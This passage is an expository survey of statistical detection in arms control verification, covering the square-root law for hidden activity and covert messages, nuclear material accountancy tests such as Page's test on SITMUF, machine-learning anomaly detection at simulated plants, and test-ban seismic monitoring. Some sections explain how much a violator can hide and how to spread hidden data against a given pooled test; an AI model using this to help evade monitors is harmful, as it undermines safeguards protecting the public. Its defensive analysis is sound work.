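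All of this depends on knowing what the noise looks like. It need not follow a bell curve, since Cai and Wu (2012) proved in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* that higher criticism remains optimal for a much wider range of noise. Errors in the assumed noise are more dangerous. Donoho and Jin applied the statistic to measurements of 3,571 genes in leukaemia patients and got a score of 6.1. If the noise were independent and followed a bell curve, the chance of a score that high would be about 1 in 20,000. When they estimated the noise by repeatedly shuffling the data, the chance was about 1 in 100. Neighbouring monitoring sites share weather, seasons and holidays, so their readings are not independent. An agency should therefore take its critical values from periods and places it has good reason to think innocent, without removing those shared influences from the data.

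### How much a violator can hide

More observations make dilution harder, but they also give a violator more places to hide. To see which effect is larger, suppose an agency can predict a plant's electricity use from its declared work, with a random daily error whose standard deviation σ is 10 MWh. A hidden activity uses δ MWh every day for n days, for a total of T = nδ.

The agency adds up the differences between actual and predicted use. Because random errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of their sum is σ√n, not σn. After 100 days it is 100 MWh. For a false alarm probability of 5%, the agency sets the threshold at 1.64 standard deviations, or 164 MWh. A violator willing to accept a 50% chance of detection can therefore use

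T = 1.64 × σ × √n

which is 164 MWh in 100 days. One who will accept only a 10% chance has to stop at about 36 MWh. The multiplier depends on the risks that each side accepts, but the square root does not.

In 400 days, the same violator could use 329 MWh at a 50% risk of detection. Monitoring for four times as long doubles the total that can be hidden but halves the daily amount, from 1.6 to 0.8 MWh. With enough observations, the share of activity that can stay hidden becomes arbitrarily small. The total keeps growing, though, so a violator who needs a fixed amount, such as the material for one bomb, can in principle get it by waiting. The agency can use sequential tests to check the evidence as it accumulates instead of waiting until the end of the period.

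The rule also applies to hidden messages. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, studied a sender who transmits a radio signal so faint that a warden mistakes it for noise. They proved that in n uses of the channel, the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while the warden's false alarm and miss probabilities add up to nearly 1, the same as if the warden were guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either the warden detects the signal or the receiver cannot read it.

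The proof uses relative entropy to measure how much the warden's observations differ with and without the signal. For a weak signal of power P in noise of power σ², the relative entropy per observation is about P²/4σ⁴. The total over n observations is n times as large, so the sender can keep it constant only by making P proportional to 1/√n. The total signal power is then proportional to √n.

Experiments on hiding data in digital images support the rule. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports close agreement for three hiding methods and four ways of detecting them. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker asked how someone should spread data across many images when an investigator pools the results. The total amount that could stay hidden at a fixed risk of detection again grew as the square root of the number of images.

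The safest way to distribute hidden data among pictures depended on how the investigator pooled the results, although Ker had expected thin spreading always to be safest. If the investigator only counted pictures with a positive score, concentrating the data in a few pictures was safest, because a very high score counted no more than a slightly positive one. If the investigator averaged the scores, the spread made no difference. Against a test based on likelihood ratios, thin spreading was best for very small amounts of data and concentration was best for larger amounts. If an agency relies on a single pooled test, a violator who knows the test can therefore adapt to it. The agency would do better to combine an average with a separate search for a few extreme readings.

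### When the square-root rule fails

The rule requires errors that are independent and average out to zero. Suppose the agency's prediction of electricity use is also wrong in the same direction every day, by an unknown amount of up to 1 MWh. This error adds up over time, so after about 270 days it can hide as much electricity use as the random error does, and from then on the hidden total can grow in proportion to time.

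Ker met the same problem with a detector for data hidden in pictures. On the main set of 14,000 pictures, the detector's average error, or bias, was 0.00018 on a scale where 1 means a picture filled with hidden data. On some other kinds of picture it was 0.005 or more. Nobody would notice a bias of that size when testing one picture, but it caused a very large number of false alarms when Ker pooled many pictures, because a constant bias looks exactly like a little hidden data in every picture. Retraining the detector on the right kind of picture removed the bias. Without retraining, the investigator could subtract the largest plausible bias and give up on detecting anything smaller, or let the likelihood ratio test estimate the bias from the pictures. A test that estimates the bias can still detect data concentrated in a few pictures, but not data spread evenly over all of them.

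Uncertainty about the noise level has a similar effect. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites proofs that a sender can transmit at a constant rate, without the square-root limit, if the warden does not know exactly how noisy the channel normally is.

The amount a violator can hide depends on the variation left after the agency subtracts everything it can explain. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, assume that the warden has all obtainable information about legitimate transmissions and can remove them before testing. The length of the hidden message is then proportional to the variance of the remainder, so halving its standard deviation cuts the message to a quarter. In the electricity example, halving σ halves the hidden total. An agency can reduce σ without adding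 sensors by using a detailed declaration or a better model of the plant. Ahmadi and colleagues also find that a sender who knows how the noise varies should put most of the signal where the remainder is noisiest, so an agency should first improve its predictions for the periods it explains worst, such as start-ups and maintenance.

### Choosing a threshold by cost and capacity

An agency should pass a record to an analyst when the expected benefit of finding a violation exceeds the cost of the review. If b is the base rate, this means passing on records for which

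likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − b) / b

If the base rate of violations is one in a million, and missing one is as bad as 10,000 needless reviews, an alarm is justified only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 100. But nobody knows the base rate of treaty violations, and few officials would agree on how bad it would be to miss one.

Review capacity is easier to measure. If analysts can examine 1,000 of every million records, the agency can set the threshold at the level that 0.1% of innocent records exceed, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean for normally distributed noise. The table shows the results for a single violation that raises its record's reading by 3 or 4 standard deviations.

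| Reviews per million records | Threshold | Detection, shift of 3 | Detection, shift of 4 | Implied cost of a miss, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.29 | 39% | 76% | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 46% | 82% | 8,500 |
| 2,000 | 2.88 | 55% | 87% | 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.33 | 75% | 95% | 84,000 |

*The last column assumes a shift of 3 and a base rate of one in a million.*

Doubling the staff so that they can do 2,000 reviews instead of 1,000 raises detection of the weaker signal by only about nine percentage points. A better sensor or prediction that increases the shift from 3 to 4 raises it by 36 points with no extra staff. Both figures assume that analysts recognise every violation in the cases they review, although people often miss targets that rarely appear.

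The last column shows the judgement implied by a staffing decision, so that officials can discuss it. An agency that reviews 1,000 records per million is acting as if a missed violation were no worse than about 8,500 unnecessary reviews. If its officials consider a secret weapons plant far more serious than that, the threshold is too high and the agency needs more analysts or another automatic check. If violations are ten times rarer than assumed, this figure is ten times higher.

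An agency can also start from the detection probability it wants. According to Allison and Herzog, the IAEA aims for about 90% in its safeguards against diversions of a significant amount of material. Reaching 90% with a shift of 3 would require a threshold of 1.72 and about 43,000 reviews per million records. With only 1,000 reviews per million, it would require a shift of nearly 4.4. The agency therefore has to set its detection target together with the number of false alarms it can handle.

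False alarms also become much more harmful after the first review. Opening an image takes an analyst a few minutes, but an unfounded request for access can damage relations with a state and make it less willing to grant the next one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. An arms control agency can set a low threshold for a first look, a higher one for buying new images or asking the state a question, and the highest for demanding an inspection, with each step requiring new evidence that makes a violation more likely.

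## Detecting small losses of nuclear material spread over time

Plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, or make it into new fuel, handle it as liquid and powder. Inspectors cannot count it as they count fuel rods, so they have to measure it, and every measurement has some error. A state could remove a little at a time and hope that the total loss stays within the measurement error. Material accountancy is the main defence against this kind of gradual removal.

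### The material balance

Accountancy works like stocktaking in a shop. Suppose part of a plant starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 490 kg. The books then say that it holds 110 kg. If the staff measure only 107 kg, the missing 3 kg is the material unaccounted for:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

With perfect measurements and no losses, MUF would be zero. In practice it almost never is, because plutonium sticks to equipment and goes out with waste, and because the measurements are inexact. Los Alamos Science (1980), the magazine of the US weapons laboratory, describes the inexactness with a simple model:

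measured amount = true amount × (1 + ε + η)

The random error ε changes with every measurement, while the systematic error η stays the same until somebody recalibrates the instrument. A scale that reads 0.5% too high does so for every batch, so weighing more batches averages out ε but does not reduce η.

An agency estimates both kinds of error for each instrument and combines them into σ, the standard deviation of MUF when nothing is missing. It raises an alarm if MUF exceeds z standard deviations. A loss of M kilograms shifts the whole distribution of MUF upwards by M, so

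detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a false alarm probability of 5%, z is 1.645.

*The Power of Priors* (Shoman and Honnold, 2022) derives the usual design rule that M must be about 3.3 times σ for the agency to detect a loss 95% of the time at that false alarm probability. For a significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, σ can be no larger than about 2.4 kg. If σ is 8 kg, the detection probability drops to 26%. If σ is 75 kg, it is 6%, barely more than the false alarm probability.

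### One yearly balance or twelve monthly ones

Suppose a plant achieves a σ of 2.4 kg for a whole year. One balance at the end of the year detects a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, however the violator spread it over the year. But if the plutonium disappeared in January, the alarm comes eleven months late. The IAEA's goal for separated plutonium is to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month, though it may allow longer in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity, according to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

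One remedy is to close the balance every month. If the monthly errors are independent, each monthly σ is 2.4/√12, or 0.69 kg. Each of the twelve tests can produce a false alarm, so to keep the yearly false-alarm probability at 5%, the agency has to raise the threshold for each test from 1.645 to 2.63 standard deviations, which is 1.8 kg.

| Time taken to remove 8 kg | Twelve monthly tests | One yearly test |
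|---|---|---|
| 1 month | almost 100% | 95% |
| 3 months | 99.9% | 95% |
| 6 months | 81% | 95% |
| 12 months | 44% | 95% |

*Detection probabilities for a yearly σ of 2.4 kg and independent monthly errors.*

An abrupt loss of 8 kg is more than eleven monthly standard deviations and would almost certainly be detected. Spread evenly over a year, the same loss is only 0.67 kg a month, which is far below the threshold, and each month's test has about a 5% chance of detecting it. The monthly tests use the same measurements as the yearly test but discard most of the information, because a result slightly below the threshold in one month is not carried into the next month's test.

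### The best test against a violator who plans around it

Avenhaus and Jaech (1981) found in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* that the overall balance, which ignores all the intermediate stocktakes, is the test most likely to detect a fixed total loss when the violator divides it among the periods in the way that is hardest to detect.

*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) shows that if the agency knew how the loss was divided among the periods, its best test would be a weighted sum of the MUFs, with weights chosen to suit that division. The agency does not know the division, and the violator will choose the one that is hardest for even this test to detect. In that worst division, the loss in each period is proportional to the covariance between that period's MUF and the total. When the errors are alike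 and independent, the losses are equal. The best weights against the worst division are all equal, so the agency adds up the MUFs. Each closing inventory then cancels against the next opening inventory, leaving the balance for the whole year.

The yearly balance depends only on the total loss, so a violator gains nothing by dividing the loss differently. The agency can therefore guarantee a detection probability of Φ(M/σ − z), with σ taken for the whole year. Any other test with the same false alarm probability does no better, and usually does worse, against the division it is least likely to detect.

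The proof treats an alarm in December as equal to one in January, which conflicts with the need for timely detection. It also assumes that the loss falls inside the chosen year. If a violator takes 8 kg evenly from July to June, each of two yearly balances includes only 4 kg of the loss. Each balance has a 51% chance of raising an alarm, and the chance of at least one alarm is 76% if their errors are independent. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) recommends instead judging frequent accounting with tests that use each new balance to decide whether to raise an alarm or keep collecting data.

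### Carrying evidence forward

The simplest such test keeps a running total of the MUFs, known as CUMUF, and compares it with a threshold after every period. It keeps most of the yearly balance's power to detect a loss. For a plant with two balance periods, Avenhaus and colleagues considered a loss that the overall balance would detect 95% of the time. The running total detected it 94% of the time if the violator split it equally between the periods and 93% if the violator took all of it in the second. The total also estimates how much is missing, which an agency needs when it asks the operator for an explanation.

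A running total responds slowly when a loss begins late, because it still contains the accumulated errors of all the earlier periods. Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories, avoids this by starting again whenever the evidence disappears. In its one-sided form, the agency expresses each MUF as x standard deviations, subtracts a small allowance k and updates a score S:

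new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + x − k)

An alarm occurs when S exceeds a limit h. Suppose k is 0.5, h is 2.5 and seven successive values of x are 0.2, −0.4, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 0.7 and 1.2. None exceeds a threshold of 1.645. S stays at 0 for two periods and then rises to 0.6, 1.0, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.7, so the seventh balance raises an alarm. The agency sets h by simulating many years without losses and choosing the value that gives an acceptable number of false alarms.

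Los Alamos Science illustrates the benefit of cumulative testing with a simulated plutonium purification line that had a material balance calculated every eight hours. A small, steady loss began at the 21st balance and ended at the 63rd. Testing each balance separately raised no alarm, but a cumulative test raised one almost immediately after the loss began.

Successive MUFs are also correlated, which complicates the choice of h. If the staff measure the January closing inventory 2 kg too high, January's MUF is 2 kg too low and February's is 2 kg too high. The SITMUF (standardised independent transformed MUF) transformation removes this correlation. The agency uses the earlier MUFs and the known size of the measurement errors to predict the next MUF if nothing is missing. It then subtracts the prediction from the actual MUF and divides the difference by its standard deviation. In the example,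 the agency would expect a high MUF in February after the low one in January, so the error would not look like a loss.

Without losses, the transformed values are independent of one another and have a standard deviation of 1. The predictions improve as the history grows, so a new loss of a given size becomes easier to detect. Shoman and Honnold call Page's test on SITMUF the workhorse of traditional accountancy and say it performs well against most loss patterns, though nobody has found a general formula for its detection probability. The test also requires the agency to know the sizes and correlations of the errors. An agency that underestimates them will get more false alarms than it planned for.

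### Why systematic error sets the limit

The amount of material a violator can hide grows with the square root of the plant's throughput only if measurement errors average out. Calibration errors do not average out, so the hidden amount can grow in direct proportion to throughput.

Los Alamos Science gives figures for an idealised plant that moves 50 kg of nuclear material a day in 25 batches of 2 kg. Each batch measurement has a random error of 2% and a calibration error of 0.5%. If b is the batch size and N the number of batches since the last calibration, the variance of receipts minus shipments is

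2b² × (N × σ²(random) + N² × σ²(systematic))

The random part of the variance grows with the number of batches, N, but the systematic part grows with N². After a month, with 750 batches in and 750 out, random errors alone would give a standard deviation of 1.5 kg. Adding the calibration error raises it to 10.7 kg, even though that error is only a quarter as large for any single batch. A loss would have to reach 35 kg to have a 95% chance of being detected. Recalibrating every day reduces the standard deviation to 2.5 kg and the detectable loss to about 8 kg, leaving aside errors in the inventories. This works only if each calibration has an independent error. If the staff always calibrate against the same faulty standard, the error persists.

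Avenhaus and colleagues studied a model reprocessing plant with a similar daily throughput, about 50 kg of plutonium. The plant processed 1,000 tonnes of used fuel a year and closed its balance every five working days. For one period, σ was 4 kg. Over 60 periods, in which about 15 tonnes of plutonium entered the plant, σ reached 154 kg if nobody recalibrated the instruments. Nearly all of this came from a 1% systematic error in measuring the input. They then compared several tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the 60 periods.

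| Test | 50 kg lost evenly in periods 1–40 | 50 kg lost in the worst pattern | 500 kg lost in the worst pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best test for that exact pattern | 99.9% | 9.3% | 94.5% |
| Running total of MUF | 11.7% | 8.5% | 90.3% |
| Page's test on MUF | 9.4% | 9.3% | 94.4% |
| Page's test on transformed MUF | 99.8% | 5.3% | 26.4% |

*Detection probabilities from Avenhaus and colleagues.*

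The hardest pattern to detect is close to an equal loss in all 60 periods. Such a loss looks exactly like a small, constant instrument error, so the transformation removes it as if it were a calibration error. This is why Page's test on transformed values misses a steady loss of 500 kg about three times out of four.

The same test detects a loss of 50 kg of plutonium almost every time if the loss covers only part of the monitoring period, because a constant error cannot change the level of material unaccounted for (MUF). When the loss ran from the first balance period to the fortieth, the test detected the change in MUF that occurred when the loss stopped. The alarm came on average at about the 50th balance, some ten working weeks after the loss ended.

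Avenhaus and colleagues conclude that an agency should run two tests together, one on the running total and one on the transformed values, and divide the permitted false alarms between them. This covers both kinds of loss but still cannot detect a steady loss of 50 kg at such a plant. Better calibration can improve detection more. If the staff recalibrated the instruments after every period and the inventory measurements had no systematic error, σ for the 60 periods would fall from 154 to 20.8 kg, and the loss needed for 95% detection would fall from about 510 to 68 kg, which is still more than eight significant quantities.

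An agency can decide which instruments to improve first by calculating how much each contributes to σ. *Exercise 2*, a tutorial for accountancy software from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, does this for an example plant with 3% errors at every measurement point. Measurements of the cylinders entering the plant and the fuel pins leaving it contribute most, because most of the material passes through those two points. The exercise therefore reduces the errors there to 1%.

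These calculations also assume that the operator reports its measurements honestly. An operator that diverts material can falsify the figures to keep MUF near zero, so inspectors have to check them by measuring a sample of items themselves.

### Can large plants meet the detection goal?

In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that large plutonium plants could not meet the IAEA's goal. His example was the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan, designed for 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Assuming a 1% measurement error and one stocktake a year, he estimated that accountancy could detect a loss of plutonium with 95% confidence only if it exceeded 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

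Lyman, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, revisited the argument 15 years later. In 2001, the IAEA still expected an error of 1% at reprocessing plants. The agency had once used a relaxed target based on what accountancy could realistically detect, but it left this target out of its 1991 criteria. Lyman points out that dropping the target could be seen as a move to stricter standards or as a way to hide how poor the methods were.

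Lyman's strongest evidence is what happened at real plants:

- At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, MUF reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator said that the plutonium was stuck inside its equipment, but the instruments that measured it there had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg. The IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing. The operator eventually spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it reported a MUF below 10 kg.
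- At Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant, the difference between the plutonium expected in the incoming fuel and the amount measured had grown to 206 kg by January 2003. Japan later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding, which left 59 kg.
- At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. The accountancy staff noticed a discrepancy only after eight months, although the operator and European inspectors had described the plant's frequent accounting as fully operational in 2001.

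None of these cases involved a known diversion, and at Thorp the accounts were the first sign of a leak that the safety instruments had missed. But the cases suggest that large discrepancies with innocent causes are common enough for an agency to get used to them. An agency that takes two years to resolve an innocent discrepancy would probably take as long to recognise a real theft.

Miller did find that weekly balances could reveal an abrupt loss of 8 kg at a large plant, which supports frequent accounting. Lyman objects that a full stocktake takes about a week, so weekly balances depend on measuring plutonium while it moves through the process, which is less accurate. In the model plant of Avenhaus and colleagues, 8 kg was only twice the standard deviation of a single five-day balance. An agency that set its alarm threshold that low every week would have frequent false alarms.

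The figure of 246 kg reflects accountancy alone. A state would also have to get the plutonium past cameras, seals and inspectors, and accountancy can be sensitive to abrupt losses even where it is weak against slow ones. Lyman's cases come mostly from older plants, and better instruments could change the numbers. But the weakness against slow losses follows from the 1% error. At a plant that processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a σ of 2.4 kg would require an overall error of 0.03%. No statistical test can close the gap between 1% and 0.03%, so the agency needs much better calibration or independent evidence.

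### Machine learning at a simulated reprocessing plant

Plants also record flow rates, tank levels and radiation continuously. These readings are cheaper than laboratory analyses of samples but mostly less accurate, and traditional accountancy makes little use of them. *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards* (Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues, 2021), a project by Sandia and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tested whether anomaly detection could find losses in such data.

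They had no data from a real plant, so they simulated about 100 different operating years of 6,480 hours each. For every hour and measuring point, the simulation produced the amounts of five radioactive isotopes, with measurement errors added, in place of the radiation readings that a real system would use. Neural networks learned the normal behaviour of three sections of the plant. For the separation columns, for example, a network predicted the next output from the previous 200 hours of input.

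A second program, an isolation forest, labeled unusual gaps between predicted and measured values. It repeatedly splits the data at random values until each point is alone. Unusual points need fewer splits because few others lie near them. Shoman and colleagues set the program to label 2% of the normal training data as unusual, so a single label was weak evidence. An alarm went off only after many labels close together, such as 10 in the last 15 hours.

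*Advances in Machine Learning for Safeguarding a PUREX Reprocessing Facility* (Shoman and Cipiti, 2020) reports results for the removal of 8 kg of plutonium over different lengths of time, with other material substituted for it. Every measurement had random and systematic errors of 1%. The benchmark was Page's test on SITMUF.

| Balance periods taken to remove 8 kg | Page's test, sensors calibrated separately | Machine learning, sensors calibrated separately | Page's test, sensors calibrated together | Machine learning, sensors calibrated together |
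|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 7% | 74% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 4% | 45% | 100% |
| 2 | 23% | 5% | 33% | 99% |

*Detection probabilities from Shoman and Cipiti.*

At first the machine learning system did little better than chance. The 2021 study used a false alarm probability of 5%, so even a system that ignored the plutonium entirely would raise an alarm about 5% of the time. The networks compared readings from different places, which made them vulnerable to calibration errors. If one sensor read 1% high and another 2% low, the difference looked like a loss or hid one. Training on data collected under several calibrations made this worse, because the networks learned to treat the variation between calibrations as normal.

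The remedy was to calibrate the sensors against each other so that they all had the same bias. Their readings could still be wrong, but the bias no longer created differences between locations. Detection of the slower losses rose from about 5% to at least 99%. Shoman and Burr (2021), in *Impact Of Safeguards Measurement Errors On Deep Neural Networks*, note that ordinary machine learning research rarely has to deal with errors of this kind. Evans (2024), in a later overview, *Safeguards applications*, also states that good results depend on particular sensor calibration and set-up.

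The comparison may overstate machine learning's advantage. If every instrument reads 1% high, receipts, shipments and inventories are all 1% too high, and MUF is wrong by only 1% of its own small value. Calibrating the sensors together should therefore help the traditional balance a great deal too. Shoman and colleagues suggest that Page's test gained little because of how each method was implemented. A fairer trial would give Page's test an error model that accounts for the shared bias. The simulation also made the biases exactly equal, which is unlikely for real instruments in different solutions and radiation fields.

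The system was trained on 100 years of data, far more than any real plant could supply, and it missed more of the hard-to-detect losses when trained on less. Its prediction errors also stayed high after a simulated disturbance, such as a leak, had ended, so the networks would need retraining. If material was being lost during retraining, the networks could learn to treat the loss as normal.

Detection also depended on the alarm rule. Different combinations of window length and number of labels all gave a 5% false alarm probability, but their detection probabilities for the most abrupt loss differed by 23 percentage points. Some rules required more labels than the number of hours the loss lasted. Shoman and colleagues expect that a system trained on one plant would work poorly at another, and that machine learning will supplement traditional accountancy for the near future.

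### Training on simulated losses

A model can also learn from examples of losses. *Neural Assessment Of Non-destructive Assay For Material Accountancy* (Grimes, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on hundreds of simulated runs of a reprocessing plant, some normal and some with diversions. On runs not used in training, the transformer often separated losses from normal operation better than Page's test did. However, it may miss a violator who chooses a pattern that nobody simulated.

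In *Limitations for Data-driven Safeguards at Enrichment Facilities* (2022), Shoman and Honnold tested that weakness on a simulated uranium enrichment plant. A supervised classifier received 144 readings, including temperatures, pressures and inferred masses, and classified 200 hours of data at a time. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of losses found and equals 1 for a perfect result. A classifier trained on one loss pattern scored 0.84 on a new pattern that affected the same part of the plant. Another classifier, trained on losses elsewhere in the plant, scored 0.01 on that new pattern, because the classifiers had learned where losses occur more than how to recognize a loss in general.

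*The Power of Priors* tries to repair this with deliberately unrealistic training losses, spread over every measured location.

| Losses in the training data | No loss | Easy loss | Harder loss | Hardest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The easy loss only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| The hardest loss only | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Large equal losses everywhere | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
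| Small equal losses everywhere | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Random losses everywhere | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

*F1 scores from Shoman and Honnold. For data without losses, the score measures how well the classifier recognises normal operation.*

Training on random losses gave the most even results on patterns that the classifier had never seen, but it also caused many false alarms, which are easy to underestimate from the F1 scores. When the data contain no losses, an F1 of 0.87 means that the classifier flagged 23% of the normal windows. A year has about 44 windows of 200 hours, so the plant would have around ten false alarms a year. Training on large losses nearly eliminated false alarms, but the classifier then almost never detected the hardest loss. Before an agency could compare these classifiers with traditional accountancy, it would need a rule that combines successive windows,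 as Page's test combines successive balances, and a trial at a fixed false alarm probability.

The simulation did not have to be accurate in every detail. When Shoman and Honnold shifted the average temperatures and pressures in the training data away from those in the test data, performance hardly changed, because the classifier relied mostly on the inferred masses. They expect errors in the simulated masses to do more harm.

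Recent work on real equipment has met the same difficulty with unfamiliar conditions. *Using machine learning to automate seismoacoustic process monitoring* (2026) used vibration and sound to follow a machine that chops used fuel for reprocessing. On data from sensors that had not supplied training data, only 53–69% of the best models' detections were correct (their precision). The study did not test for missing material.

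New reactor designs may extend the accountancy problem beyond fuel plants. In a molten-salt reactor the fuel is a liquid, so inspectors cannot count fuel assemblies as they do at most reactors today. Stewart (2025), in *Exploring Acquisition-Pathway Analysis of a Generic Molten-Salt Fast Reactor*, proposes simulating the physics of the whole reactor to find which measurements would change if someone removed material.

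## Detecting a small explosion among earthquakes

The test-ban network has to look for an explosion that could happen anywhere, whereas inspectors at a reprocessing plant know where the plutonium should be. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the network and a data centre in Vienna. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities, according to CTBTO (2026).

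Finding a test involves three tasks. First, a station has to detect a signal. The data centre then associates signals from several stations with one event, which gives a time and a place. Finally, somebody has to identify the event as an explosion or an earthquake. The National Academy of Sciences' *CTBT Monitoring Capability* (2002) points out that the data centre only assists with identification, because the treaty leaves that judgement to each member state.

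### From ground motion to a list of events

Fifty primary seismic stations send their recordings to Vienna continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations send theirs on request. Software reports a detection when the ratio of the average ground motion over a short recent period to the average over a longer one exceeds a threshold. This works for almost any kind of signal because it doesn't depend on the signal's shape. Many stations are arrays of sensors spread over several square kilometres. Adding the sensors' recordings together strengthens the signal from a passing wave and partly cancels the noise. In theory, an array of 16 sensors can detect a wave four times weaker than a single sensor can.

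A second program searches for event times and locations that would explain the detections, since a wave from one event reaches each station after a predictable delay. Analysts correct the automatic list and look for events it missed. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues report in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* that between June 1999 and May 2023 the software listed 1.27 million events and analysts released 760,000 in the reviewed bulletin. The reviewed bulletin averaged 87 events a day.

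*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that only about 60% of the reviewed events started on the automatic list. If that share held for the whole period, analysts discarded or merged roughly 800,000 automatic entries and added about 300,000 events that the software had missed. Since 2018, analysts have also received suggestions from NET-VISA, a machine learning program. It uses past bulletins to estimate how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, then searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections. If a sensitive station near a proposed event recorded nothing, the program assigns the event a lower probability.

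Many small events are still missing from the bulletin. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a regular proportion, so if the bulletin lists fewer small ones than that proportion predicts, some are missing. Kitov examined more than 5,000 events since 2003 in and around western China and found such a shortage below about magnitude 4.0. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in ground motion.

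CTBTO says the network can currently identify events consistent with a nuclear test down to about 500 tons of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 100 tons for detection worldwide. The figures may differ because identifying an explosion takes a clearer signal than detecting one.

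Seismic stations can detect smaller explosions when they are closer to the test site. The Soviet Union carried out 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and Western seismologists documented most of them at the time from distant stations. After the Soviet Union broke up, archives from nearer stations became available and revealed 26 more explosions, most of them below a kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT), according to the National Academy of Sciences.

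### Matching signals to earlier explosions

A correlation detector can find weaker signals because it uses their shape. It slides a template, the recording of an earlier event, along the new data and calculates how well the two match at each moment:

C = Σxᵢwᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σwᵢ²)

Here x is the new recording and w is the template. C equals 1 for a perfect match and stays near 0 for unrelated noise. The template's amplitude cancels out, so analysts can use the recording of a large explosion to detect a small one at the same place.

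A signal with a tenth of the amplitude of the noise around it is too weak to see on a chart. When the template lines up with it, C averages about 0.1. For random noise alone, C has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the number of independent measurements. If an array supplies 2,500 of these, the standard deviation is 0.02, so a C of 0.1 is five standard deviations above the average for noise. Kitov reports that detectors can find signals this weak in computer-generated noise, but that real noise is less random, which makes the task harder.

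The practical gain from cross correlation is uncertain. Bobrov, Kitov and Rozhkov (2013), in *Waveform cross correlation for seismic monitoring of underground nuclear explosions*, estimated that it lowers the smallest detectable amplitude by a factor of two to three compared with the data centre's standard detector. Kitov now cites a factor of ten. In the region around western China, a two- to threefold reduction would make the bulletin complete down to magnitude 3.5–3.7, and a tenfold reduction would make it complete down to 3.0.

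Sensitive detectors also produce many false detections, which association has to remove. Kitov set the threshold so low that a station could report a detection once a minute, and allowed errors of up to two seconds in the arrival times. If all of these detections were independent noise, a given station would have about one chance in 15 of seeming to confirm an event proposed from another station's data. For one template, noise would create a false four-station event every two or three days, but a false five-station event only about once a month. With Kitov's 76 templates, requiring five stations could still let through about two false events a day. Kitov's actual rule gives more weight to stations that often detect events in the area, and analysts would still have to check the results.

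The method also needs a template from an earlier event, which for stations at regional distances must have occurred within several kilometres of the new one. Correlation is therefore most useful at known test sites and least useful when a state tests somewhere new. *Examining Seismicity Surrounding the PE1-A Chemical Explosion With a Dynamic Correlation Processor* describes software that makes its own templates. A simple detector picks out new signals, and the software then searches for repetitions of each one. This fills gaps in the template collection, but it cannot help with the first explosion at a new site.

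A match with a template recording does not show whether an event was an explosion. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) used recordings of North Korean nuclear tests as templates and also found five aftershocks. The waves from the aftershocks looked very different from those of the explosions, but the events were close enough together for the detector to respond to both.

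### Can an earthquake hide an explosion?

In 2012 the US National Research Council concluded that earthquake signals could not effectively mask explosion signals. Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025) tested this conclusion with correlation detectors in *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*. They added recordings of real explosions to real earthquake data because very few recordings contain both an explosion and an overlapping earthquake, and simulations do not reproduce the high-frequency waves of small explosions accurately enough.

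Researchers took recordings of explosions in Nevada from an array called NVAR. They reduced the amplitude of each recording to imitate a smaller explosion, added it to the array's data at a chosen time and ran the detector on the sum. Some of the injected signals fell in quiet periods and others overlapped with earthquakes. The researchers repeated this for many amplitudes and thousands of signals to calculate how often the detector succeeded under each condition.

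| Signal to detect | Without interference | With overlapping earthquake signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-ton buried explosion | 97% | 37% |
| Repeating natural events, such as those in a swarm | 92% | 16% |

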